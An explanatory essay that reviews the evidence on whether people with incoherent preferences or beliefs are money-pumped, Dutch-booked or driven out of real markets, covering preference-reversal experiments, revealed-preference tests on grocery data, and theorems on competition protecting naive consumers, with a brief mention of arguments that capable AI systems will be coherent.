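# Are incoherent choosers exploited or driven out of real markets? The evidence, and what it implies for AI agents

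## What is incoherent choice, and how could a market punish it?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and in much of philosophy, of how a consistent person chooses when outcomes are uncertain. The person attaches a number (a utility) to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the highest total. Hardly anyone does this sum in their head, and the theory does not ask them to. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that people whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions will choose *as if* they were doing it. These conditions are the expected-utility axioms, and in the version that Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends there are four:

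- Completeness: given any two options, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a chooser who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: a chooser who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery ticket with some chance of A to an otherwise identical ticket with the same chance of B.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, the chooser will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, and will keep B when that chance is large enough.

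An incoherent chooser is a person, firm or program whose choices break one of these axioms, or whose stated probabilities break the rules of probability. Such choosers need not be stupid. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes the smaller amount whenever the taste is the same. But the drinker can tell one lump from three, and likes three better. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Each preference is sensible on its own, but together they form a cycle.

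A board that votes by majority can also have circular preferences, even when every member is consistent. Suppose a third of the members rank three plans A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

### Money pumps

Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a cent each time to swap the one she likes less for the one she likes more. She owns A. A dealer offers her C in exchange for A and one cent, and she accepts. He then offers B for C and a cent, and she accepts again. Finally he offers A for B and a cent, and she accepts. She now has A again and three cents less. A thousand rounds would cost her $30, even though she wanted to make every swap. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the chooser, that is certain to leave the chooser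 worse off than not trading.

The philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues published the first example in 1955, about a university dean who takes bribes to swap job contracts. In Gustafsson's retelling, a new professor pays the dean $20 three times and ends up with the original contract.

A chooser who knows the dealer's whole plan can escape this simple version by reasoning backwards. She sees that if she takes B, she will then pay to get A back and end up where she started, three cents poorer. She prefers C to that, so she stops at C, having paid one cent for something she prefers to A.

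Gustafsson answers with a scheme in which the payment comes first. The dealer offers to go away for one cent. If the owner of A refuses, he will offer to swap her A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to swap it for C at no charge. She works backwards again. She would accept the last offer and take C, so at the offer before it she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with B, and she would rather keep A and lose a cent. So she pays, with full knowledge of the scheme, to keep something she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

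He constructs money pumps that work against people who violate completeness, transitivity or independence, even if they foresee the pump. He finds no such pump for continuity. A person who violates that axiom may pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk, which looks odd but is not a sure loss. These arguments are about what reason requires of a chooser. They don't show whether anyone has run such a scheme on a real person, or how long it worked.

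### Dutch books

A Dutch book is the equivalent of a money pump for probabilities. It is a set of bets or trades, each acceptable to the chooser, that together guarantee a loss. Under the rules of probability, no probability is negative, a certain event has a probability of 100%, and the probability that one or the other of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Either it rains or it doesn't, so the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 100%.

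Suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. He considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays one dollar if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells him both for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so he loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If he had given each event a 40% chance, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from him for 80 cents and collected a dollar, again making 20 cents.

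If a person's betting prices break the rules of probability in any way, some set of bets at those prices guarantees that person a loss. In 1955, two mathematicians independently proved the converse, that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti called probabilities open to a Dutch book "incoherent", and the term is still used.

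The theorem does not guarantee that an incoherent person will lose money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, such a person may refuse to bet, may never meet anyone clever enough to profit, or may even gain. The man with the two 60% probabilities would make 20 cents for certain if a careless dealer bought both tickets from him at his own prices. To profit from the inconsistency, an opponent must spot it, take the right side of each bet and find the person willing to keep betting.

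### Losing money without being incoherent

The literature on irrationality often conflates three of the reasons people lose money. The first is incoherence, as defined above. The second is false belief, where a person's probabilities are consistent with each other but do not fit the world. The third is deception or weak bargaining, where the other side knows more or can hold out longer.

A coherent chooser with false beliefs can lose money to an incoherent one, as the same rain tickets show. Suppose it rains on six days in ten. Ann is incoherent because she gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance. Bob gives rain 10% and no rain 90%, which is coherent but badly wrong. Bob will sell a rain ticket at any price above 10 cents, and Ann will buy one at any price below 60. If they trade one ticket a day at 30 cents, Ann gains 30 cents a ticket on average and Bob loses the same amount, so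 after a hundred days he is down by about $30. Experience would correct most people in Bob's place, but if he began with no doubt about the 10%, no amount of rain would change his mind, and he would still satisfy every axiom.

*How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) gives a grimmer example, in which a coherent belief does more harm than an incoherent one. It is coherent to believe with 99% probability that HIV does not cause AIDS and with 1% probability that it does. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief and delayed a treatment programme, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. It is incoherent to believe with 99.9% probability that HIV causes AIDS and with 1% probability that it does not, because the probabilities add up to 100.9%, but a government that believed this would have handed out the drugs.

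People who reason consistently may be no more accurate in practice than people who don't. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, surveyed 133 men, nearly all of them economists, at the main annual economics conference in the United States. They asked how likely a man with prostate cancer is to test positive on a common screening test, how likely a man who tests positive is to have the cancer, and how common the disease is. Men who gave answers that were consistent with each other were, if anything, less accurate about the risk of the disease than those who did not. The survey covered a single medical topic, and it was large enough to detect a moderate link between consistency and accuracy but could have missed a weak one.

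A chooser with coherent preferences and true beliefs can still go broke. Suppose a gambler values every extra dollar equally and can bet at even money on a coin that, as he rightly believes, lands heads 60% of the time. Each dollar he stakes on heads returns $1.20 on average, so he maximizes expected utility by staking everything he has on every toss. After ten tosses he has about a 0.6% chance of being rich and otherwise has nothing, though he has made no mistake by his own standards.

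Deception can make even a coherent buyer lose money. A buyer who pays too much for a car because the seller wound back the odometer may have ideal preferences and may have weighed the evidence perfectly. Gustafsson therefore insists that in a proper money-pump argument the dealer must know nothing that the victim doesn't, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. A buyer can also get a poor deal without being deceived. If a seller would accept $5,000 and the buyer would pay $8,000, both gain from a price of $7,900, and the buyer's small share of the gain may reflect only that he needed a car by Monday.

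A single bad purchase can come from any of these sources. Someone who buys an overpriced phone warranty may overestimate how often phones break, may have believed a salesman's lie, or may accept at $8 a month what he would refuse at $96 a year. Only the buyer swayed by how the price is quoted is incoherent, but the shop's accounts look the same in all three cases. Much of the evidence about customers' losses likewise shows that they lost without showing why.

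### Pumped, overcharged or driven out

"Punished by the market" is also a loose phrase. In the most severe case, the money pump, the victim would have done better not to trade at all. Much more often, people pay more than necessary for something worth having. Suppose a customer chooses a bank account because it has no monthly fee, then pays $60 a year in overdraft charges. The account is worth $200 a year to her before charges, and another bank would have charged $20 in all. She is $40 a year worse off than she could have been, but $140 better off than with no account. Her bank has exploited her in the broad sense that it has profited from her error, yet she could go on like this for fifty years without risking ruin.

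A chooser is driven out, as distinct from exploited, when its wealth or market share shrinks until it no longer matters. Economists call this process market selection, the shift of wealth or share through trade towards some kinds of behaviour and away from others. It can happen without an exploiter, as it did to the gambler with the favourable coin. Exploitation also doesn't always drive the chooser out. A customer with a salary refills her account every month, so losses that would close a firm only make her a little poorer.

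Economists who study overcharging call consumers naive if they fail to foresee a charge or their own future behaviour, and sophisticated if they foresee these. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018) build their survey, *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, around the hidden price, a charge that naive consumers ignore when they buy but end up paying. They list three kinds of mistake that can produce one. A customer may misread the contract, misjudge how he will use the product, or get a statistical fact wrong, as when he concludes from one cured patient that a quack's treatment works.

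The distinction between naive and sophisticated people is older than that survey, and an influential model of it concerns self-control. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, ask the reader to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February nearly everyone picks April 1, but when that day arrives, many put the work off. Their model explains this with a single fraction, β, by which people multiply all future costs and benefits. In February both dates are in the future, so people compare 7β with 8β and choose the shorter job. On April 1 they compare 7 with 8β, and anyone whose β is below seven eighths will wait. With a β of 0.8, eight hours of work two weeks away feel like 6.4.

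Naive and sophisticated people can have the same β, but in February the naive person sincerely expects to do the work on April 1, while the sophisticated person expects to put it off and may look for a way to commit herself in advance. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that a sophisticated person can nevertheless do worse than a naive one when the temptation is to enjoy something now rather than to delay a chore. She expects to give in later, so she sees little point in holding out and gives in at once.

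Neither kind is a clear case of incoherence. On any single day, the person's preferences may satisfy all four axioms, even though her choices on different days don't fit one fixed set of preferences. The naive person also has a false belief about herself, and this is the fault that firms can profit from. Evidence that firms profit from naive customers is therefore good evidence that markets punish mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they punish incoherence itself.

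Writers on artificial intelligence, including the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009, in *AGI-08 Talk*) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*), have used the older arguments to predict that capable AI systems will be coherent. In its simplest form, their reasoning is that incoherent choosers invite exploitation and that competition removes those who are exploited.

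## Has anyone actually been turned into a money pump?

People do make circular choices. In four experiments published in 1989 and 1991, the economists Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked 576 people to choose between a long shot at a large prize, a safer bet on a smaller prize and a fixed sum, two at a time. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reports that 14% of the 1,856 sets of answers formed the same cycle: the safer bet over the long shot, the long shot over the fixed sum, and the fixed sum over the safer bet. Only 3% formed the opposite cycle, and random slips would be unlikely to favour one direction so heavily. A dealer could easily find people who choose this way, but the experimenters only recorded the choices and did not trade on them.

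Arkes and colleagues searched a large research database for articles that mentioned money pumps or Dutch books together with transitivity. None of the 107 articles they found showed a dealer repeatedly exploiting a person's circular choices among three or more options.

Their searches on other kinds of incoherence turned up almost as little. Adding a third option to a menu can reverse a person's preference between the first two, but none of the 200 publications they found on this showed that it left anyone worse off. Hundreds of studies show that people change their choice when the same facts are worded differently. In that research, the only signs that people ended up worse off came from classroom negotiations that could affect business students' grades.

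In 2011 they also wrote to the roughly 1,000 researchers on the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, asking for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, sicker or less accurate. Respondents named ten studies, and only one seemed worth a closer look. In it, people placed hypothetical bets as if two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all. An older study had found much the same with real payoffs, but neither study tested whether people would keep betting that way once someone exploited it.

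This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence of costs is not evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or looked for them, found nothing and failed to get the result published.

### Trading against preference reversals

The nearest thing to a money pump run on real people uses preference reversal, a pattern that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. One bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. Another gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people take the safer bet when they have to pick one, but many of the same people ask more for the long shot when they have to name the lowest price at which they would sell each.

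This quirk has held up in further tests. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among gamblers staking their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments meant to discredit the finding but confirmed it instead. When they paid people according to their decisions, 70% of the choices of a safer bet were made by people who had put a higher price on the riskier one.

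Arkes and colleagues show how a dealer could profit. Suppose a woman prefers lottery ticket A to ticket B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. She has $2. The dealer sells her B for $5, which leaves her $3 in debt. He offers her A in exchange for B, and she accepts because she prefers A. Then he buys A from her for $3, which clears her debt but leaves her with no ticket and without her original $2.

Most people who reverse in this way probably don't have circular preferences. Braga describes a 1990 experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman included a fixed sum among the options to find the cause of each reversal. Of the 620 reversals they could test, only 10% involved a true cycle. In about two thirds, the person priced the long shot and then preferred a smaller sum to the bet. These people gave different answers to two versions of the same question.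 A dealer can profit from either kind of reversal if he can hold people to all their answers.

Lichtenstein once tried to money-pump a student in an interview that she and Slovic transcribed. The student had chosen the safer of two bets all three times, yet valued it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. She talked him through the trades. He would pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safer bet and sell that back to her for 401. He saw at once that she was 149 points ahead, laughed, and asked how many times they were going to do this. But he still thought each of his answers was right and was reluctant to change them. He could have escaped by cutting his price for the long shot to 399, but he said that this would only make him look rational, and that he didn't think the bet was worth so little. He wouldn't have been happier playing the long shot either.

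### What happened when the losses were real

Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and closely related inconsistencies, but only four tested whether people lost money as a result.

The earliest experiment was by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*. Their subjects went through six pairs of bets, choosing one from each pair and pricing both, then repeated the exercise. One group was told that the experimenters might make any trade that fitted the subjects' own answers, but not told about a money pump. After each run, the experimenters carried out one cycle of trades like the one above for every reversal in that group, for real money. Someone who would not sell a ticket for less than $5 may sensibly refuse to pay $5 for it, so the experimenters repeated the study with a pricing method that avoided this problem. The results were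 much the same.

In the group that lost money, the average number of reversals fell from 2.42 per person in the first run to 1.60 in the second, and the average gap between the two prices in a reversal fell from $3.27 to $1.77. If these averages can be multiplied, the dealer's takings dropped from about $8 a person to less than $3. In the group that faced no dealer, the average number of reversals fell only slightly, from 1.89 to 1.68. Arkes and colleagues nevertheless report that the trading made reversals about 39% cheaper but not rarer. The figures fit both accounts because the exploited group started with more reversals than the other group and ended with about as many. Its number of reversals fell by a third between runs, but the two groups differed little in the second run.

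The clearest results come from Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. They presented one pair of bets at a time and took anyone who reversed through a losing cycle of trades, repeating the pair until their answers were consistent. Of 83 people, 29 reversed on the first pair, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 losing cycles. Only five of those 29 reversed on the second pair and none on the third. Another 17 people reversed for the first time on the second or third pair. The share of people reversing fell from 35% on the first pair to 19% on the second and 8% on the third.

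Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, gave their subjects more rounds. Reversals fell from a third of answers at the start to half that rate after three rounds of trading and below 5% after the ninth. This consistency also carried over to hypothetical questions with nothing at stake, including lotteries whose prize was an experience such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent mainly by lowering the price they put on the long shot.

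Cherry and Shogren (2007) found in *Rationality Crossovers* that only two of 54 participants were still reversing their preferences after three rounds. They also explained the money pump to some people with made-up examples, without taking their money, and this worked as well. So people may not need to lose money to learn, as long as someone shows them how they would lose it.

### Harmless, or costly and soon corrected?

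These results fit two views of incoherence. It may be mostly harmless, since it took an experimenter with a prepared script to make anyone lose money. Or it may be costly, but people stop as soon as they notice the cost. Arkes and colleagues allow for both views, concluding that there is little evidence that incoherence is costly, or that people fail to learn when it is.

Inconsistent choices probably do little harm when no dealer is there to exploit them. In 1994 the economist Glenn Harrison calculated that subjects in an earlier experiment had lost an average of 0.64 cents per decision by answering inconsistently. Braga thinks this is too low, because the calculation treats some of people's stated prices as their true values, which nobody can observe. Even so, few people would bother to think harder to save an amount around that size. Some of the inconsistency may also be carelessness.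 *Preference Reversals*, by Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, re-examined the existing data and found that stable preferences plus random error could explain the results when the payment scheme rewarded truthful answers.

Once a dealer appeared, though, reversals cost dollars instead of fractions of a cent. Most people gave them up within a few rounds, and nobody in the experiments kept paying indefinitely. So the experiments support the second view when someone is trading against the mistake.

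It is much less clear whether people learn the same lesson in ordinary markets. The dealers in these experiments took the money within minutes of the mistake, in plain view. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, argue that outside the laboratory such transparent pumping is found only in confidence tricks. They suspect that people avoid those more by following simple rules, such as ignoring strangers who come to the door with an offer, than by having consistent preferences. Competition between sellers may also make pumps rare. Braga also objects that Chu and Chu's subjects never played any of the bets. They had no reason to care what a bet was worth to them, and only had to find answers that the experimenter could not use against them.

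Some evidence comes from markets without a dealer. In a 1996 experiment by the economists James Cox and David Grether, groups of five people sold the same bets in five auctions in a row. At first, 75% of choices of the safer bet clashed with the auction prices, but by the fifth auction only 28% did. Loomes and colleagues have another explanation for this drop. The person who asked the least sold the bet at the second-lowest asking price, so the price everybody saw was below what most of them had asked. If people drift towards the last price they have seen, their prices will fall over time, and those for long shots will fall furthest because people are least sure what a long shot is worth. Their choices and prices will then clash less often, even though they have learned nothing about their own preferences.

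Loomes and colleagues ran an experiment that controlled for this drift. It covered two anomalies, preference reversal and people's habit of asking more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. Repeated trading in the market alone narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices but did not make preference reversals rarer, although people trading with a dealer had learned to avoid them in two or three rounds.

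### How much could a dealer take from ordinary shoppers?

Economists can also use people's purchases to work out what a dealer could earn from them, even if they have never met one. Suppose bread costs $1 a loaf and milk $2 a bottle in one shop, and the prices are reversed in another. At the first shop, a man buys one loaf and two bottles for $5, though two loaves and one bottle would have cost $4. At the second, he buys two loaves and one bottle for $5, though one loaf and two bottles would have cost $4.

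Each time, he could have bought the other basket and kept a dollar. His first purchase suggests that he prefers the milky basket, but his second suggests the opposite. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out cycles like this one, including longer ones that run through many baskets. Some utility function could explain all of a person's purchases if and only if they satisfy GARP. Because the purchases involve no gambles, GARP tests much the same kind of consistency as transitivity does, and doesn't test independence.

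A dealer who knew the man's habits could buy each basket in the shop where it costs $4 and sell it to him in the other shop for $5, earning $2 on the $10 he spends. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) call this proportion, here 20%, the money pump index. The index measures how badly a set of purchases breaks the axiom. As they say themselves, the dealer is imaginary, and nobody need have made the dealer's trades.

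They applied it to the grocery shopping of 494 households in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993, recorded at supermarket checkouts. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods, so that a household stocking up on coffee one week would not look inconsistent the next. Over the two years 396 households, or 80%, broke GARP at least once, but the breaches were small. The typical index was about 6%, which comes to $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213, and few households had an index above 10%. Breaches were also rare within each household, with the median household inconsistent in two of the 325 pairs of periods. The 6% is a share of what a household spent in the periods that clashed, so a dealer could not have taken 6% of its food budget year after year.

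Even the small breaches may not be real. The researchers used shelf prices, but some customers paid less with coupons. They tested whether price errors of that size could produce the breaches, and could not rule this out for any of them. The test leans towards excusing the shoppers, though. The researchers had to assume errors only a fifth as large before about 5% of the breaches looked too big to be accidents.

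A household's 26 periods can form about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles, far too many to check, so the study looked only at cycles of up to four periods. In a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) showed that calculating the average or median index over all of a household's breaches is impractical for large data sets. They proposed using the largest and smallest values instead, which a computer can find quickly. The size of the problem also depends on the measure used. An older measure, by the economist Sidney Afriat, is the share of the budget one must allow as waste before the contradictions disappear. For the same households, it is typically only about 2%.

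A deeper difficulty is that a person can be open to this sort of dealer without being irrational. In *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) imagine a shopper who buys one unit each of two festive goods when they cost $1 apiece, and two of each at the height of the season, when they cost $2 apiece. A dealer could buy four units early for $4 and sell her two of them for $2. In season, he could buy two more for $4 and sell her the four he then holds for $8, ending up $2 ahead. But the shopper wants more of these goods at that time of year. Her purchases satisfy GARP, because the larger basket would have cost $4 at the early prices and she spent only $2. Echenique and colleagues' index leaves out such cases, since it counts only cycles in which the dealer gains at every step. A change of taste can still produce a breach of GARP, though. Echenique and colleagues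 looked for this effect in purchases of ice cream, which people buy mostly in summer, and found that comparing summer with winter gave no larger breaches than comparing winter with spring.

It is also hard to say how many breaches would be a lot. When the researchers simulated 494 households that spent the same budgets as the real ones but at random, only three or four broke GARP, fewer than in the real data. This suggests that GARP is easy to satisfy by accident, so even a clean record is little evidence that somebody chooses carefully.

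### Near misses, and markets whose prices don't add up

Proposed examples of money pumps in ordinary life tend to have other explanations. The person who started the LessWrong forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* had been thinking about the question on and off for months without finding a convincing case. Other users suggested casinos, but a gambler may be paying for the excitement. They also suggested people who take out an expensive loan before every payday for decades, but someone who badly wants money two weeks sooner every month is at least consistent.

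The best candidate was an acquaintance of one user. He would buy a new games console, find that he couldn't pay the rent, and sell the console to friends for much less than he had paid. A few months later he would do it again. Nobody admitted to planning this. Like the victim of a money pump, he kept returning to where he started with less money. But the story is second-hand, and it seems more like bad planning than a circular preference, because what he wanted changed when the rent fell due.

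Prediction markets come closer to a Dutch book. On sites such as Polymarket, people trade tickets that pay a dollar if some event happens. As with the rain tickets, exactly one of the "yes" and "no" tickets will pay, so anyone who can buy both for 95 cents is guaranteed a profit of 5 cents.

However, the loss need not come from anyone's incoherence. Suppose Carol thinks an event has a 40% chance of happening and offers a "yes" ticket for 45 cents. Dave thinks it has a 55% chance, and so a 45% chance of not happening, and he offers a "no" ticket for 50 cents. Each has consistent beliefs and expects to make 5 cents. A third trader buys both tickets for 95 cents and collects a dollar whatever happens. This trader is in effect a middleman, because selling a "no" ticket for 50 cents is the same bet as buying a "yes" ticket for 50 cents. Dave could have bought Carol's ticket for 45 cents instead,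 and the middleman kept the 5-cent difference.

If Carol had made both offers herself, she would have been the victim of a true Dutch book, with a certain loss of 5 cents, but the prices on the screen would have been the same. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing who placed each order, which the total profit traders make from such gaps doesn't show. When the offers come from different people, the market's prices can be incoherent even if each trader is consistent, just as a board's votes can be circular when every member is consistent, and the market has no money of its own to lose.

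Stock markets raise the same problem. A reviewer suggested to Arkes and colleagues that the many analysts looking for mispriced shares must be making money from other people's incoherence. They replied that an investor's error need not be an inconsistency, and cited a study which found that stock returns vary with the weather.

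## Can a seller run a money pump when other sellers compete?

In the experiments that ran money pumps on people with preference reversals, the experimenter was the only dealer, so nobody else could offer a better price for a ticket that the subject was about to sell too cheaply. Shops and banks usually have rivals, which can profit by offering the customer a better deal. A customer who is about to lose $2 to one dealer will switch to another who takes only $1.

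*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Laibson (2018), gives the example of a man who thinks that eating an apple will save his life. He would pay $10 million for one, but the market sells him apples at the same price as everyone else, so his mistake costs him nothing. If he thinks that only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge him the full $10 million. The second belief is no sillier than the first, but it makes the farmer a monopolist.

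### One dealer against several

Laibson also works through a money pump on a naive consumer who lives for three days. She starts with three units of food for day one, two for day two and one for day three (3, 2, 1). Her satisfaction from each day's food is the natural logarithm of the amount, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Like the people in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, she multiplies satisfaction from all later days by β, which is one half here.

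On day one she gives days two and three the same weight, so she would like equal amounts on both. She expects to feel the same way on day two, but by then she will give day two twice as much weight as day three.

A dealer offers her (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) for her (3, 2, 1). On day one she values the two equally, since both score about 1.445, and slightly more would make her prefer the offer. She accepts, and the dealer keeps 0.17 of a unit. The next day she has 1.46 units for each of the two remaining days and wants more now. The dealer offers (1.84, 0.92), she accepts again, and he keeps another 0.16. She ends up with (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), which is less on every day than she started with, and the dealer has gained about a third of a unit from her original six.

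He could not do this to a sophisticated consumer with the same tastes. She knows that on day two she will trade until she has twice as much for that day as for day three, so she judges each offer by the bundle she will end up with. Her starting bundle already has that ratio, and Laibson calculates that no cheaper bundle with the same ratio would satisfy her as much, so the dealer has no profitable offer to make.

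Now suppose that several dealers compete for the naive consumer, until she can trade one unit of food on any day for one unit on any other. On day one she trades half a unit of day two's food for half a unit of day three's. On day two she changes her mind and trades it back.

| | One dealer | Competing dealers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After trading on day one | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
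| After trading on day two | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

She is just as naive as before, and she has gone round in a circle, but it has cost her nothing.

### Laibson and Yariv's theorem

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove more generally that in a competitive market no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. This holds even if her preferences change from day to day and she is completely wrong about how she will behave in future.

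*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) sets out the theorem's assumptions in a version with three periods and no gambles. Consumers know present and future prices, which do not change as the days pass. They always want more, though each extra unit adds less satisfaction than the last. Their preferences are also time-separable, which means that satisfaction from one day's consumption does not depend on what they consumed on another, so total satisfaction is the sum of each day's satisfaction.

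At fixed prices, every trade exchanges things of equal value, so a consumer's wealth can fall only if she leaves some of it unspent. A consumer who always wants more spends everything, so what she finally consumes costs exactly as much as what she began with. She therefore cannot end up with less on every day than she began with, because that bundle would cost less.

Time-separability matters because without it a person may want to be poorer. Selden and Wei retell Laibson and Yariv's own example. On day one, a woman cares only about how much she will eat on day three. On day two, she will maximize ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she eats on each day and α is between zero and one. Suppose α is one half, food on one day trades one for one with food on another, and she eats nothing on day one. If she reaches day two with 0.5 of a unit, she will save all of it for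 day three. If she reaches it with 0.8, she will eat 0.6 and save only 0.2, so on day one she would rather have the smaller amount.

She would therefore rather give away 0.3 of a unit on day one than carry it forward. Eating it that day would not help, because food eaten on day one also reduces what she saves on day two. She gives the food away because, unlike the naive consumer, she foresees all of this. Real tastes often fail to be time-separable, since yesterday's cigarette affects how much a smoker wants today's, but an ordinary habit is not enough to make someone throw wealth away.

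Dutch books also become plausible when trading is costly, but only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour, according to an earlier version of *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004). Suppose each trade in the three-day example costs a twentieth of a unit. The naive consumer still thinks the trade on day one is worthwhile, and on day two she pays again to reverse it. She finishes with about (2.98, 1.95, 0.98), which is less on every day than if she had not traded. A sophisticated consumer would see that the trades cancel out and would not trade. If competition has pushed the fee down to what trading costs the dealer, nobody profits from the naive consumer's loss, so she has been money-pumped but not exploited.

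The theorem also weakens the case that economists make against inconsistent preferences, which Laibson divides into two versions. One is that money pumps will bankrupt people with such preferences, who will then stop mattering to the economy. The other is that pumps are rare, so the preferences must be rare too. If competition prevents pumps, they would be rare even in a market full of inconsistent people, and those people would not go bankrupt from them.

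Inconsistent people may be hard to recognize. Selden and Wei identify a class of changing preferences for which naive and sophisticated people consume the same amounts, and one unchanging utility function explains their choices. They prove that such people, too, can be safe from Dutch books in a competitive market, even if their preferences are not time-separable. Laibson's three-day consumer belongs to this class. By Selden and Wei's formula, she consumes the same amounts as a consistent person who gives the three days weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓. Yariv and Laibson argued in 2004 that under mild conditions a consistent model could explain any pattern of demand. By 2007 they had found that inconsistent preferences lead to different market outcomes, and they had worked out a test for these. They still held that an observer cannot infer from the absence of Dutch books whether people's preferences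 are consistent.

### Safe from a pump, but still worse off

A consumer can be safe from money pumps and still be worse off for having traded. Laibson gives the sophisticated consumer a different starting bundle, (2.5, 2, 1.5), and at competitive prices she finishes with (3, 2, 1). This is not a Dutch book, because she still has six units in all and has more on day one than before. But by her own standards on each of the three days, she would have been better off with the original bundle. She eats more on day one because she knows that on day two she will eat two thirds of whatever is left.

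A contract that bound her to a better plan would help. Laibson says this would work only if she foresees the problem, the contract allows for unexpected events, and no third party offers to undo it. The last condition is hard to meet in a competitive market, where somebody can usually make money by lending to a person who wants to break a savings plan.

Competition between lenders can still produce fairly sensible plans for borrowers who misjudge their own patience. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), a borrower thinks she may turn out to be either patient or impatient, while the lenders know she will be impatient. In the model's equilibrium, she often spreads her consumption over time much as a borrower known to have the average of the two degrees of patience would, so her plan is roughly that of someone more patient than she is.

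### Mistakes that rivals do not undo

Rivals protect the three-day consumer because each can profit by offering her a slightly better price. They don't need to correct her beliefs or even know about them. Rivals have less opportunity to profit this way when consumers make other mistakes.

Some mistakes by buyers let every seller charge extra, even when many compete. Suppose that buyers choose among identical products, misjudge each by a random amount, and buy whichever looks best. Each buyer then has a favourite, and its seller can charge more for it. Laibson reports that this markup shrinks as sellers enter, but how fast depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, going from ten sellers to a thousand cuts the markup only by about half, and with a million sellers it is still 32% of what it was with ten. If the errors are spread evenly between two limits, a thousand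 sellers bring the markup down to 1% of what it was with ten.

Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study buyers who look at one person who has already bought a lottery ticket and buy one if that person did well. Suppose a $50 ticket has one chance in ten of paying $100. It is worth $10 on average, but one newcomer in ten will meet a winner and pay $50. They show that such buyers can be exploited even without a lottery seller, through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value. Since the asset yields nothing, one speculator's gains must come from others. In a working version, *Money pumps in the market* (2006), they add that the market mechanism limits the size of the exploitation.

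Laibson and Yariv's theorem assumes that people know future prices, so it doesn't cover these buyers, who don't know what they will get for the asset. Their mistake is also closer to a false belief, like Bob's about the rain, than to incoherence.

Probability weighting is a clearer case of incoherence. It is part of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge risks. In this theory, people compare outcomes with a reference point, such as what they have now, feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size, and give small probabilities too much weight. Overweighting small probabilities breaks the independence axiom. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012), in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, prove that under nearly every version of the theory in use, a firm can design gambles that earn it as much as it likes on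 average.

A simplified example is a buyer who minds losing a dollar twice as much as she enjoys winning one and treats a 1% chance as if it were 10%. A seller offers her a 1% chance of gaining $2,000 and a 99% chance of losing $100. To her the gain feels worth 10% of $2,000, or $200, and the loss feels like $200 at most, so she doesn't object. The seller makes $79 on average. If he multiplies both sums by a thousand, she still won't object, and he will make $79,000 on average. This isn't strictly a money pump, because one buyer in a hundred wins, but a buyer who kept accepting would almost certainly be ruined.

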